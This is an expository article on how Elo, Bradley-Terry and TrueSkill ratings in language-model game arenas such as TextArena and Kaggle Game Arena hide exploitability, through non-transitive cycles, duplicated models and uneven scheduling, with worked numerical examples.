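# Why arena ratings of language agents in games understate exploitability

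## What game arenas report and what exploitability means

A game arena is a platform that runs games between AI agents and ranks them by their results. Since 2025, several arenas have done this for language models. A program describes the state of the game in text, the model replies with a move in text, and the outcome counts towards a public leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each agent a rating, which summarises how it did against the arena's pool, meaning the agents that take part. Exploitability, a quantity from game theory, is how much the best possible opponent could win from an agent. An agent with a high rating can still be badly exploitable, and the leaderboard would not show it.

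Arenas exist because language models eventually reach the top of fixed tests. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that models score nearly perfectly on older benchmarks and proposes a relative measure, which has no upper limit and can rank models as long as they differ in ability. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google's announcement of a second arena, similarly argues that a game gets harder as the opponent gets better. A relative score avoids the ceiling of a fixed test, but it has meaning only in relation to the opponents who produced it.

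### From a match to a rating

TextArena is an open-source collection of text games with an online league. The sample script from Guertler and colleagues sets GPT-4o-mini against Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a choice of tic-tac-toe or a spelling game. In tic-tac-toe, the environment, which is the program that holds the board and enforces the rules, determines whose turn it is and sends that player an observation, a text description of the position. The model's text reply is its action. The environment extracts the move from the reply, updates the board and reports whether the game is over. If it isn't, the process repeats for the next player. When the game ends, the environment gives each player a reward, a number that records how the game went for that player.

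To play a rated game, the developer swaps one call in the script for its online version and supplies a model name, a description and an email address. The script now runs only one player. The platform finds the opponent, which may be someone else's model, one of the platform's own or a human. After the match, it updates the ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers designed for matching players in online games. Each new player starts with a mean of 25, which estimates its skill, and a standard deviation of 25/3 (about 8.3), which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. A win raises the mean and a loss lowers it, regardless of which moves produced the result, and the deviation generally shrinks as games accumulate.

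A win need not reflect good play, either. Guertler and colleagues warn that results depend partly on whether a model understands the rules and the format, and that some reasoning models reveal their cards or their secret role mid-game. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* models TextArena results by separating premature endings, such as timeouts and repeated invalid moves, from the wins, draws and losses of completed games.

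The platform doesn't formally restrict submissions and only asks developers to give different variants of a model different names. When Guertler and colleagues wrote their paper, it had rated 283 models, including 64 official ones that the platform hosted itself. All human players shared a single entry called "Humanity". The paper lists 74 games, some of them still unfinished: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. The software package's October 2025 release, *textarena 0.7.4* (Guertler, 2025), lists more than 100 games, and the MindGames competition at that year's NeurIPS conference ran on the same software.

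When an arena has open entry and many games, each pair of agents plays few matches in each game. The dataset behind *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* holds about 38,000 matches among 57 models in 30 two-player games, with human players included. The 57 models form 1,596 pairs, which makes 47,880 combinations of pair and game, so on average a pair has played a given game less than once. TrueSkill can still rank all the agents because it links them through shared opponents, but there can be little or no record of direct play between most pairs in most games.

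### Kaggle Game Arena's schedule

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025. Its pool consists instead of well-known models from the large laboratories, and its first game was chess. The arena launched publicly with an eight-model knockout with expert commentary, but the ranking was to come from an all-play-all system, for which Google announced over a hundred matches between every pair of models. The first list used fewer, as Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers as giving "40+ matches per pairing".

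In February 2026 the arena added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles played in conversation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives Elo ratings for chess and an "Equilibrium Rating" for Werewolf. The all-play-all format continued for a while longer in chess. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the arena ran a complete tournament of 18 models, with 40 games for each of the 153 pairs.

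It has since dropped that format because of its cost. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the arena as of November 2026, with ten games, 39 models and 147,015 episodes. An episode is one complete match, which in poker means 100 hands. Each pair of models now plays at most 40 games of chess and 200 episodes of poker, and a scheduler sets the actual number. It fits a rating model to all results so far in that game, uses the fit to compute a confidence about which of two models is stronger, and schedules fewer games for the pair once that confidence passes 95%. The arena spent $1.4 million, whereas playing every scheduled pair to its maximum would have taken 384,200 episodes and cost about $3.8 million at list prices.

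The scheduler works well for ranking. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed it on the complete chess tournament, it used 24% of the games and still ordered 98.9% of the pairs as the full tournament had. But it does this by playing fewer games between mismatched models. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of the 40 games allowed, while pairs 500 or more points apart used 15.5%, or about six games. Suppose a weak model had a trick that beats the leader. Based on results from other pairs, the scheduler would predict a win for the leader and give that pair few games in which the trick could show, so it is a poor way to look for weaknesses.

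The leaderboard also ignores the size of each win or loss. The arena records each episode only as a win, a draw or a loss, so losing a few chips over 100 hands of poker counts the same as losing all of them.

### Exploitability

Both arenas collect game results that can be used to build a payoff matrix, a table with a row and a column for every agent. Each cell holds the row agent's average result against the column agent. A rating reduces an agent's row to one number. The opponent mix, which is the share of the agent's games played against each opponent, determines how much each cell counts.

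Exploitability is measured against the best possible opponent, which may not be in the pool, so the table may not contain the result needed to calculate it. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, sets out the terms needed to define exploitability in poker. A game between two players is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation a player can tell apart from others. The value of the game for a given seat is the average result that perfect play guarantees from that seat against any opponent. Checkers, which is in the Kaggle suite, is a draw under perfect play, so its value is zero. In Four in a Row, also in the suite, the first player can force a win, so if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value is 1 for the first player and −1 for the second.

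A best response to a strategy *s* is the strategy that wins the most against *s*, with no regard to how it would do against anyone else. Write *v* for the value of the game from the agent's seat and *u*(*s*, *b*(*s*)) for the agent's average result when it plays *s* and its opponent plays a best response *b*(*s*). Then

exploitability(*s*) = *v* − *u*(*s*, *b*(*s*))

The subtraction matters in games that favour one seat. The first player wins Four in a Row under perfect play, so an agent that moves second and loses to a perfect opponent has an exploitability of −1 − (−1) = 0 from that seat. An agent that moves first and loses could have won, so its exploitability from that seat is 1 − (−1) = 2.

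Nobody knows *v* for a game as large as full-scale poker, but if the players swap seats after each game, the value of the pair of games is zero by symmetry. Johanson and colleagues therefore average the amounts that a best response wins from the agent in each seat. A strategy with zero exploitability does at least as well as the value of the game against any opponent. A pair of such strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

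The formula applies only to two-player zero-sum games, but arenas also run many other kinds. In Kaggle's Bargaining game, both sides can gain or both can get nothing, and TextArena includes the prisoner's dilemma and Diplomacy. In such games, the opponent that earns the most for itself may not be the one that hurts the agent most, and there may be no single "value" against which to measure a loss.

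Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out in full. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is zero. Suppose a pool has eleven agents: eight always play scissors, one always plays rock, one always plays paper, and one picks among the three with equal probability. Each agent plays every other equally often.

| Agent | vs rock | vs paper | vs scissors | vs random | Average in this pool | Exploitability |
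|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.7 | 1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.7 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always-rock comes first by a wide margin because it wins a point from each of the eight scissors players and loses only one, to paper. But its exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows, and paper, which beats it every round, comes last. The random player cannot lose on average to anybody, yet it ends level with the scissors players, who are as exploitable as rock. It also gains no points on average from weak opponents. To beat scissors on average, an agent has to play rock more often than paper, which makes it exploitable. For example, an agent that plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each wins 0.25 per round from scissors and loses 0.25 per round to paper.

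Removing the paper player from the pool raises always-rock's average to 0.89 and leaves no agent that beats it. An agent's within-pool exploitability is the most that any agent already in the pool wins from it. For always-rock, this falls from 1 to 0, but its actual exploitability is still 1 because its strategy has not changed. Within-pool exploitability is therefore a lower bound on actual exploitability, apart from sampling error.

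### Why the best opponent matters

A rating measures an agent's average performance against the opponents in the pool, while exploitability measures how badly it can be beaten. The rating is the right measure for someone who expects the same opponents in the same proportions. Plomecka and colleagues state that their ratings are conditional on the pool, the set of games and the episodes played.

Chess shows how much the condition can hide. At the launch of Game Arena, Google noted that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every frontier language model "without a doubt". The leaderboard compares language models only with one another, so it shows a clear leader and a spread of more than 1,600 Elo points, but not that a freely available program would beat them all. The example also shows a limit of exploitability as a measure. If a best response wins every game against every model,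 all the models have the same maximal exploitability, and the number no longer separates a good player from a hopeless one. Exploitability is also a worst case, and real opponents may never find the best response to a complicated agent. The amount they can exploit it lies somewhere between the average and the maximum.

How close an opponent comes to fully exploiting an agent depends on how well the opponent can study it, and a deployed agent is easy to study. A fixed version of a model keeps the same weights, so a weakness remains after someone finds it. TextArena let anyone play against its 64 official models for free, and Guertler and colleagues planned to publish records of games between humans and leading models. An opponent with that kind of access can try many approaches and reuse the one that works. The failed attempts count in the agent's average results, but they don't protect it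 once the opponent has found a successful approach.

An opponent who has found a winning approach also decides how often to use it. In the pool of eleven, always-rock met paper in one game out of ten and averaged +0.7. Once other players learn that it always plays rock, they can all play paper, and its average falls to −1.

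## How Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill average over opponents

Always-rock led the pool of eleven because most of its opponents played scissors. Any arena that published plain averages would also reward agents for meeting weak opponents. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 language models play a strategy game against each other, in 3 to 15 matches each, and warned that their points per match were not directly comparable because they had faced different mixes of opponents.

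Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill give each agent one number for its strength and predict a result from the difference between two agents' numbers. They give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. This works well if agents differ only in overall strength. But an agent may beat most opponents and lose badly to one in particular, and a single number cannot represent both facts. The agent's rating is a compromise between them that depends on how often it faced each opponent.

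### Elo

The physicist Arpad Elo developed his system in 1959, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give the usual form of its prediction. An agent rated *d* points above its opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. After the game, the agent's actual score *S* changes its rating:

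new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

The constant *K* sets how fast ratings change, and the opponent loses as many points as the agent gains. If *K* is 24, an agent gains 12 points for beating an equally rated opponent. An agent rated 400 points above its opponent gains 2.2 points for a win and loses 21.8 for a defeat, so it needs ten wins to make up for one loss.

The Elo update uses no information about the opponent except its rating. An agent that plays eleven opponents equally often, all rated 400 points below it, could win ten games out of eleven against each of them, or it could beat ten of them every time and lose every game to the eleventh. Its score is 10/11 in both cases, which is what Elo predicts, so on average its rating stays the same even if one opponent always beats it.

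### Bradley-Terry

Elo processes games one at a time, so recent results count for more. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the same kind of prediction but fits all the results at once. This suits fixed versions of language models, whose strength doesn't change between games. Kaggle Game Arena uses it, and so does *SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents. Each agent *i* has a strength *γ*(*i*) greater than zero, and

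probability that *i* beats *j* = *γ*(*i*) / (*γ*(*i*) + *γ*(*j*))

Taking 400 × log₁₀ *γ*(*i*) as the rating turns this into Elo's formula. The fit looks for the strengths under which the recorded results would have been most probable. Plomecka and colleagues write the logarithm of that probability as

Σ *W*(*i*) log *γ*(*i*) − Σ *N*(*i*, *j*) log(*γ*(*i*) + *γ*(*j*))

where the first sum runs over agents and the second over pairs. *N*(*i*, *j*) is the number of games between *i* and *j*, and *W*(*i*) is the total score of agent *i* over all its games, with a draw counting as half a win. The results enter only through these totals. Two sets of results with the same schedule and the same totals get exactly the same ratings, whichever opponents the wins came from.

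At the best fit, every agent satisfies the condition

*W*(*i*) = Σ *N*(*i*, *j*) × (probability that *i* beats *j*)

with the sum running over *i*'s opponents. In other words, the fitted strengths reproduce each agent's total score, but they need not reproduce its score against anyone in particular. If every pair plays equally often, the ranking is simply the order of the agents' average scores.

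Kaggle's combined leaderboard also averages across ten games. It divides the weight of each result by the number of results in that game, so every game counts equally, however many episodes it has. This weighting does not change the mix of opponents within each game, which the scheduler sets.

### TrueSkill

TextArena and the MindGames competition use TrueSkill. Guertler and colleagues chose it partly because it can handle teams and games with more than two players, and because it reached a reliable estimate sooner than Elo in their experiments.

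*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) treats a player's skill as an unknown number and describes the current estimate with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. In each game, each player's performance is drawn from another Gaussian, centred on that player's true skill, with the same standard deviation *β* for everyone. The player with the higher performance wins.

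With two players and no draws, the update takes a few lines. Call the winner 1 and the loser 2, and let

*c*² = 2*β*² + *σ*₁² + *σ*₂²

*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / *c*

so that *t* is the winner's lead before the game, relative to the total uncertainty about the result. It is negative if the result was an upset. The new values are

winner's mean: *μ*₁ + (*σ*₁² / *c*) × *v*(*t*)

loser's mean: *μ*₂ − (*σ*₂² / *c*) × *v*(*t*)

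winner's variance: *σ*₁² × (1 − (*σ*₁² / *c*²) × *w*(*t*))

and the loser's variance changes by the same rule, with *σ*₂ in place of *σ*₁. Here *v*(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* divided by the area under it to the left of *t*, and *w*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) × (*v*(*t*) + *t*). The function *v* is close to zero after an expected win and large after an upset.

On Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, *β* was half the starting *σ*, or about 4.2. With this *β*, when one newcomer beats another, the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2.

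Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean keeps lucky newcomers from topping the table. Xbox Live displayed *μ* − 3*σ*, a deliberately low estimate, so that only players who were very likely to be good reached the top. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on the competition by its organisers and participants, lists agents by mean instead. In the division without a limit on model size, the first agent listed for Codenames, a word-guessing game for teams, had played one game. Its mean was 31.4 and its standard deviation was 6.7, which gives 11.3 on the Xbox scale. The seventh agent had a mean of 30.4 after 75 games and would have scored 26.2. The organisers dealt with this by requiring 30 games to qualify.

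*σ* measures the uncertainty about an agent's single skill number, not how much its results vary between opponents, so a small *σ* doesn't show that the agent performs consistently. Every win or loss makes *σ* smaller, though the system can add a small amount back between games in case skills change. Upsets shrink it faster than expected results do. Suppose an agent has a mean of 30, its opponent has a mean of 20, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The agent's variance falls by 0.5% if it wins and by 2.3% if it loses. An agent that repeatedly loses to one weak opponent therefore gets a lower mean and a smaller *σ*.

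The confidence intervals published around arena ratings have the same limitation. Plomecka and colleagues compute theirs by resampling each pair's recorded episodes and refitting the Bradley-Terry model 500 times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a combined rating of 424, with an interval from 416 to 432. The interval shows how much the rating could have varied by chance, given the same opponents and schedule. It could be just as narrow if the leader lost every game to one of the other 38 models.

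### How badly an agent with a high average can lose

Suppose one opponent accounts for a share *w* of an agent's games. If the agent loses all of those games, its average score can be at most 1 − *w*, which it reaches by winning all the others. So an agent with an average score of *m* could be losing every game to any single opponent whose share is at most 1 − *m*.

An agent that scores 90% may lose every game to an opponent it meets in one game out of ten. In a full round-robin with 39 models, the size of Kaggle's pool, each opponent accounts for 1/38 of a model's games, or 2.6%. A model could therefore average 97% and still lose every game to one opponent.

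Above that share, the average guarantees a minimum score against the opponent. If the agent with the 90% average meets an opponent in a fifth of its games, it must score at least 50% against that opponent, because perfect results in the other games contribute only 80 of the 90 percentage points. But an opponent outside the pool has a share of zero, so an agent can average 100% and still lose to it every time.

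### A leader that loses to the last-placed agent

An example with four agents shows how this affects a ranking. A beats B and C 80% of the time. B and C are evenly matched, and each beats X 90% of the time, but X beats A 95% of the time. The last column of the table gives the averages after four more copies of X join, making five copies in all. The copies also play each other and score 50% on average.

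| Agent | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs X | Average with one X | Average with five X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 80% | 5% | 55.0% | 26.4% |
| B | 20% | – | 50% | 90% | 53.3% | 74.3% |
| C | 20% | 50% | – | 90% | 53.3% | 74.3% |
| X | 95% | 10% | 10% | 50% (copies) | 38.3% | 45.0% |

When there is one X and every pair plays equally often, A comes first and X last. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 9 Elo points above B and C and 88 above X. Those ratings imply that A will beat X in 62% of games, but A actually wins only 5%.

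With five copies of X, A falls to last place, although no agent has changed how it plays. Its rating is about 336 points below B's, which implies that A beats B in 13% of their games, but A actually wins 80% of them. A would lose the lead with even one extra copy of X, since it would average 42.5% and B 62.5%.

Copies can also make an agent look stronger than it is. If eight copies of B join the original four, A's average rises to 73% and X's falls to 18%. A now looks dominant, but it still loses 19 games out of 20 to X. A's worst result is 5% in all three pools, so a ranking by worst result would not have changed.

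Each of these averages correctly describes how A does against a particular population. But an arena's population depends on who chose to enter and how many versions they submitted, which has little to do with the opponents an agent will face elsewhere.

### Inserting models to change a ranking

Copies of an agent can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. A's advantage over C is far greater than the other two results would suggest. If the pool has ten copies of B, the games against B dominate the fit, so Elo puts A only 98 points above C and predicts that A will win 63% of their games. In another of their examples, one agent beats both of its rivals head to head but gets the same Elo rating as one of them, because that rival beats the third agent by a larger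 margin.

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues tested how far someone could deliberately exploit this in preference arenas. In these arenas, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, rather than having the models play games. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the votes into a ranking. The study used over 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena, the best known of these arenas.

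For each target model, up to ten copies were added of the model whose duplication would help the target most. The copies were given the same results as the original, and the ratings were fitted again. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most were between one and seven. Targets moved most easily when they were just below a tight cluster of rivals, where a small gain in rating is enough to pass several models.

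Fleisig and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the Bradley-Terry ranking with the Borda count, an election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose A and B are competing for first place, and a third candidate, C, enters whom most voters rank below A but above B. Each of these voters now gives A an extra point and B none. A gains on B with every additional candidate like C, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or B. In the four-agent pool, the copies of X help B against A in the same way, because B usually beats X and X usually beats A.

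The order of two models also depends on which other models are included, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the rankings. Leaving out one family, such as all the Claude models, moved some of the remaining models by up to four places relative to the rest. Part of that movement is noise, because removing the same number of votes at random also moved some models.

The study also found that up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised models by as much as 20 places, and that up to 10,000 extra comparisons on prompts that suited the target, such as prompts in a language it handles well, raised them by up to 15. Combining inserted models with chosen prompts raised a model by 45 places in the most extreme case. Inserted models have a direct equivalent in games because the rating formula is the same, but dishonest votes do not, because the rules of a game determine the winner.

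The size of the effect in a game arena is still unknown. The researchers simulated their attacks on recorded votes rather than a live leaderboard, and they assumed that a copy would perform exactly like the original. They found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. As a defence, they gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased from 2.74 places to 2.81. Some methods that weight opponents by a game-theoretic equilibrium are unaffected by exact copies.

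Near-copies accumulate in game arenas even when nobody is planning an attack. The MindGames competition received 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops between battlefields. In the final stage, seven of the ten highest-rated Colonel Blotto agents in the category with no limit on model size were variants of one team's model. Judging by their names, some differed only in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. An agent with a good counter-strategy to that model would have gained points from all seven. Kaggle chooses the models in its pool, but those 39 models come from four companies and include close relatives such as Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

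### Who plays whom

The match schedule can change how often an agent faces each opponent, even if the pool stays the same. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that the final Elo ratings depend on the schedule unless the agents' true win probabilities fit a single rating scale exactly. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the agents, because these make the ratings easy to work out by hand.

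The ratings of A, B and X from the four-agent example depend on which pairs the arena schedules, even when no agent changes how it plays. If the arena schedules only A against B and B against X, A ranks first, 241 points above B, and B is 382 above X. If it schedules only B against X and X against A, B is still 382 points above X, but X is now 512 above A, so A ranks last, 893 points behind B.

Real schedules are less extreme, but many favour opponents of similar rating. TrueSkill's designers wanted evenly matched games because players enjoy them more. They score a possible match by its probability of a draw, relative to the highest probability possible. For two players who each have a standard deviation of 1, this quality score is 0.97 if their means are equal and 0.25 if they are ten points apart. Herbrich and colleagues add that close matches are also the most informative, because their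 outcomes are the hardest to predict. That is true as long as the ratings predict well. When they predict a pair's results badly, the most informative match may be one whose outcome seems certain from the ratings.

In the four-agent pool, A and X are at opposite ends of the rating table, so matchmaking would rarely pair them. If they play each other a sixth as often as the other pairs do, X accounts for only one in 13 of A's games, and A's lead over B grows from 9 points to 170. A's lead over X grows to 442 points, so the model predicts that A beats X 93% of the time, though A's true win rate against X is still 5%. The wider gap would also tend to make matchmaking pair them even less often.

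Kaggle's scheduler reduces games between distant models by about the same factor. As safeguards, it starts a pair that has no results yet with the full number of planned games, and it can add games if its confidence falls later. But that confidence is about which model has the higher fitted rating, not which one wins when the two meet. In the pool with five copies of X, more games would keep raising the scheduler's confidence that B has the higher rating, although A wins four out of five of their games.

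Matchmaking pairs agents with similar ratings. If an agent's most dangerous opponent has a similar rating, the two will meet often and the losses will lower the agent's rating. But a specialist that beats one leading agent and few others is likely to have a low rating, so the leading agent will seldom meet it.

Agents can also gain rating points from weak opponents when the matchmaker supplies them. During the open first stage of MindGames, the organisers kept simple baseline agents online so that competitors always had an opponent. *MINDGAMES* reports that competitors inflated their ratings by collecting wins against these baselines. Rating systems award few points for an easy win, but this prevents inflation only if the predicted chance of winning is accurate. An agent that always beats a baseline gains points from each win, even if its predicted chance of winning was 91%. For the final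 stage, the organisers mostly matched the competitors' agents with each other and fixed the baselines' ratings. Herbrich and colleagues had seen related behaviour on Xbox Live, where some human players protected their ratings by choosing opponents carefully or by no longer playing.

### Why stable ratings do not show that the model fits

A rating system may show no sign of trouble, such as ratings that never settle, when A beats B, B beats X and X beats A. Hamilton and colleagues prove that, for a fixed schedule that connects all the agents, exactly one set of ratings makes every agent's expected rating change zero, even if results are non-transitive. This set is also the Bradley-Terry fit.

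Exactly one set of ratings is left unchanged, on average, by the next update. Ratings that are very far apart imply near-certain results, but the true results are less lopsided, so on average the next update pulls the ratings closer together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one unchanged set exists. There cannot be two, because different sets of ratings never predict the same total scores for all agents.

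The original four-agent pool has such a point at the ratings given earlier. If *K* is 24, A gains an average of 6.9 points per game against B and another 6.9 per game against C, because it beats both more often than the ratings predict. It loses an average of 13.8 points per game against X. These amounts cancel, so A's rating stays the same on average, even though the predictions are badly wrong for all three opponents.

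In practice, Elo ratings never stop changing, since each game moves them a little, but how often they take each value can become stable in the long run. Hamilton and colleagues could not prove that this happens in their setting. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) credits the mathematician David Aldous with a 2017 proof of this kind of convergence for any number of players. According to *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024), an agent's long-run average rating generally still differs from its true rating.

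Ratings can also be unstable without a cycle. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) gives an example with just two players, who cannot form one. The first player wins three of every five games, and the system updates the ratings after each batch of five. The update step is so large that the rating overshoots every time and jumps back and forth between two values. A smaller step would stop the jumping, but it would not correct the wrong predictions for A, because A's gains and losses cancel at the same point for every value of *K*. Finding these errors requires comparing the predictions with the results of individual pairs, as tests for cycles do.

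## Cycles that a single rating cannot represent

In the four-agent pool, A usually beats B, B usually beats X, and X usually beats A. Because of this cycle, no ranking can put each of them above the agent it beats. Elo requires a consistent ranking, and its formula also fixes how large each advantage must be, given the others. Real results can break that second requirement even without a cycle.

### The condition for an exact fit

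The rule is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. In Elo, the log-odds that one agent beats another are proportional to the difference between their ratings, and 400 points correspond to 2.30. Going around a loop of three agents, the rating differences cancel:

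(*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)) + (*r*(*j*) − *r*(*k*)) + (*r*(*k*) − *r*(*i*)) = 0

The log-odds must therefore cancel as well. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that this is all Elo needs. If *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that *i* beats *j*, some set of ratings reproduces every win probability exactly if and only if

log(*p*(*i*, *j*) / *p*(*j*, *i*)) + log(*p*(*j*, *k*) / *p*(*k*, *j*)) + log(*p*(*k*, *i*) / *p*(*i*, *k*)) = 0

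for every three agents. Longer loops then cancel too, because they break up into triangles.

The log-odds of A beating B, B beating X, and X beating A are 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94, which add up to 6.53. A single rating per agent would make them add up to zero. With the first two unchanged, that would require A to beat X in 97% of their games, but A wins 5%.

Log-odds of 6.53 equal 1,134 Elo points. The gap between A and X differed by the same amount between the two sparse schedules described earlier. Each schedule left only one route between A and X, and the gap was the sum of the log-odds along that route. Hamilton and colleagues show that two routes give the same gap only if the log-odds around the loop they form sum to zero.

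### Splitting the results into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition to separate the results that ratings can represent from those they can't. They arrange the log-odds for all pairs of agents in a matrix and rate each agent by the average of its row, counting its result against itself as zero. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the matrix. Subtracting them leaves the cyclic part, in which every row averages zero, so each agent's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others.

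| Pair | Win rate of the first agent | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vs B, A vs C | 80% | +1.39 | −0.25 | +1.63 |
| A vs X | 5% | −2.94 | +0.32 | −3.26 |
| B vs C | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B vs X, C vs X | 90% | +2.20 | +0.57 | +1.63 |

This pool is almost entirely cyclic. The two parts of the matrix are orthogonal, so their sums of squared entries add up to that of the original matrix, and the cyclic part contributes 96% of the total.

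The transitive part also puts B 43 Elo points above A, although the Bradley-Terry fit had A 9 points ahead. Log-odds grow without limit as a win rate approaches 100%, so A's heavy losses to X count for more in an average of log-odds than in an average of scores. The two methods are certain to agree only when every loop sums to zero, and when the cyclic part is large, they can rank different agents first.

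### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo adds an estimate of the cyclic part to the usual prediction. Each agent keeps its rating and also gets a short vector of numbers. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, *g* and *h*, and

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) + *g*(*i*)*h*(*j*) − *h*(*i*)*g*(*j*)

Swapping the two agents reverses the sign of the added term, as it should, but the term can still favour A over B, B over X and X over A. In the four-agent pool, the row-average ratings reproduce all six results when combined with the vectors (1.63, 0) for A, (−0.82, 1) for B and C, and (0, −2) for X. For A against B, the added term is 1.63 × 1 − 0 × (−0.82) = 1.63, which is the cyclic part in the table. Larger pools may need longer vectors.

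Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for seven variants of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle. A variant that used a value network beat one that used a policy network in 70% of games, the policy variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value variant in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these pairings, giving the value variant a 41% chance against the policy variant and 58% against Zen. With two extra numbers per program, the method changed these predictions to 72% and 46% and got all three favourites right.

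Rating each player with a vector of several numbers takes more data than rating each with one. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and votes on language models, and rejected it for all eight. Yet when they predicted each game from the games before it, a system with one skill number per player (Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill) had the lowest error on seven of the eight. The exception was Hearthstone, a card game, where the data covered only 27 types of deck with more than 4,600 games each. In simulations, Elo also did best when each player had few games, and vectors could overtake it when each had many.

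When an arena has little data, plain Elo may predict results better even though its model is wrong. But prediction error averaged over the games played gives little weight to pairs that seldom meet, such as a leader and the specialist that beats it. Multidimensional Elo also depends on the pool, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that adding clones can still manipulate it.

### Wrong rankings without a cycle

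In a cycle, every log-odds term is positive in the direction of the wins, so the sum can't be zero. But a nonzero sum doesn't imply a cycle, because the sum around a loop of three agents can be large even when the agents have a clear order.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can get the order wrong even when there is no cycle. Suppose P beats both Q and R in 55% of games, while Q beats R in 95%. The log-odds from P to Q to R and back to P add up to 2.94, but Elo requires them to add up to zero. If every pair plays equally often, P averages 55% and Q averages 70%. Elo therefore places Q first, 77 points above P, and predicts that P wins 39% of their games instead of 55%.

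If P beats both opponents with probability *γ* and Q beats R with probability *δ*, Q overtakes P whenever *δ* is greater than 3*γ* − 1. At *γ* = 60%, Q needs to beat R more than 80% of the time. If P wins more than two thirds of its games, Q can't match or overtake it.

Tang and colleagues prove that this reversal can't happen in the long run if every pair of agents is equally likely to meet and the better of any two agents does at least as well as the other against every third agent. P fails the second requirement because it beats Q but does worse than Q against R. If the schedule is uneven, Elo can misplace agents even when the agents and their results both meet the second requirement.

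Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each agent two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of a win are the difference in strength multiplied by both agents' consistencies. This model fits P, Q and R exactly with strengths of 2.94, 1.47 and 0 and consistencies of 0.07, 2 and 1, respectively. P's low consistency keeps its results close to even, but its high strength makes it the favourite against both Q and R.

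This fails for some pools without cycles. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that the transitive part can still rank players in the wrong order, both in Bertrand and colleagues' method and in multidimensional Elo. They give a game with a clear order that Bertrand and colleagues' method breaks into cyclic parts only. To fix this, they compress the margins before fitting Elo, so that a 55% win rate counts nearly as much as 95%. P's two narrow wins then outweigh Q's one large win, and P comes first.

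A large cyclic part is therefore weak evidence that a pool contains cycles. The direct test is to look at who beats whom. If every pair has a winner, checking groups of three is enough, because *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. The statisticians Kendall and Smith based a standard measure of consistency on the number of these three-player cycles. The count needs a baseline, because if coin flips decided every pairing, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle on average.

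### The spinning-top account

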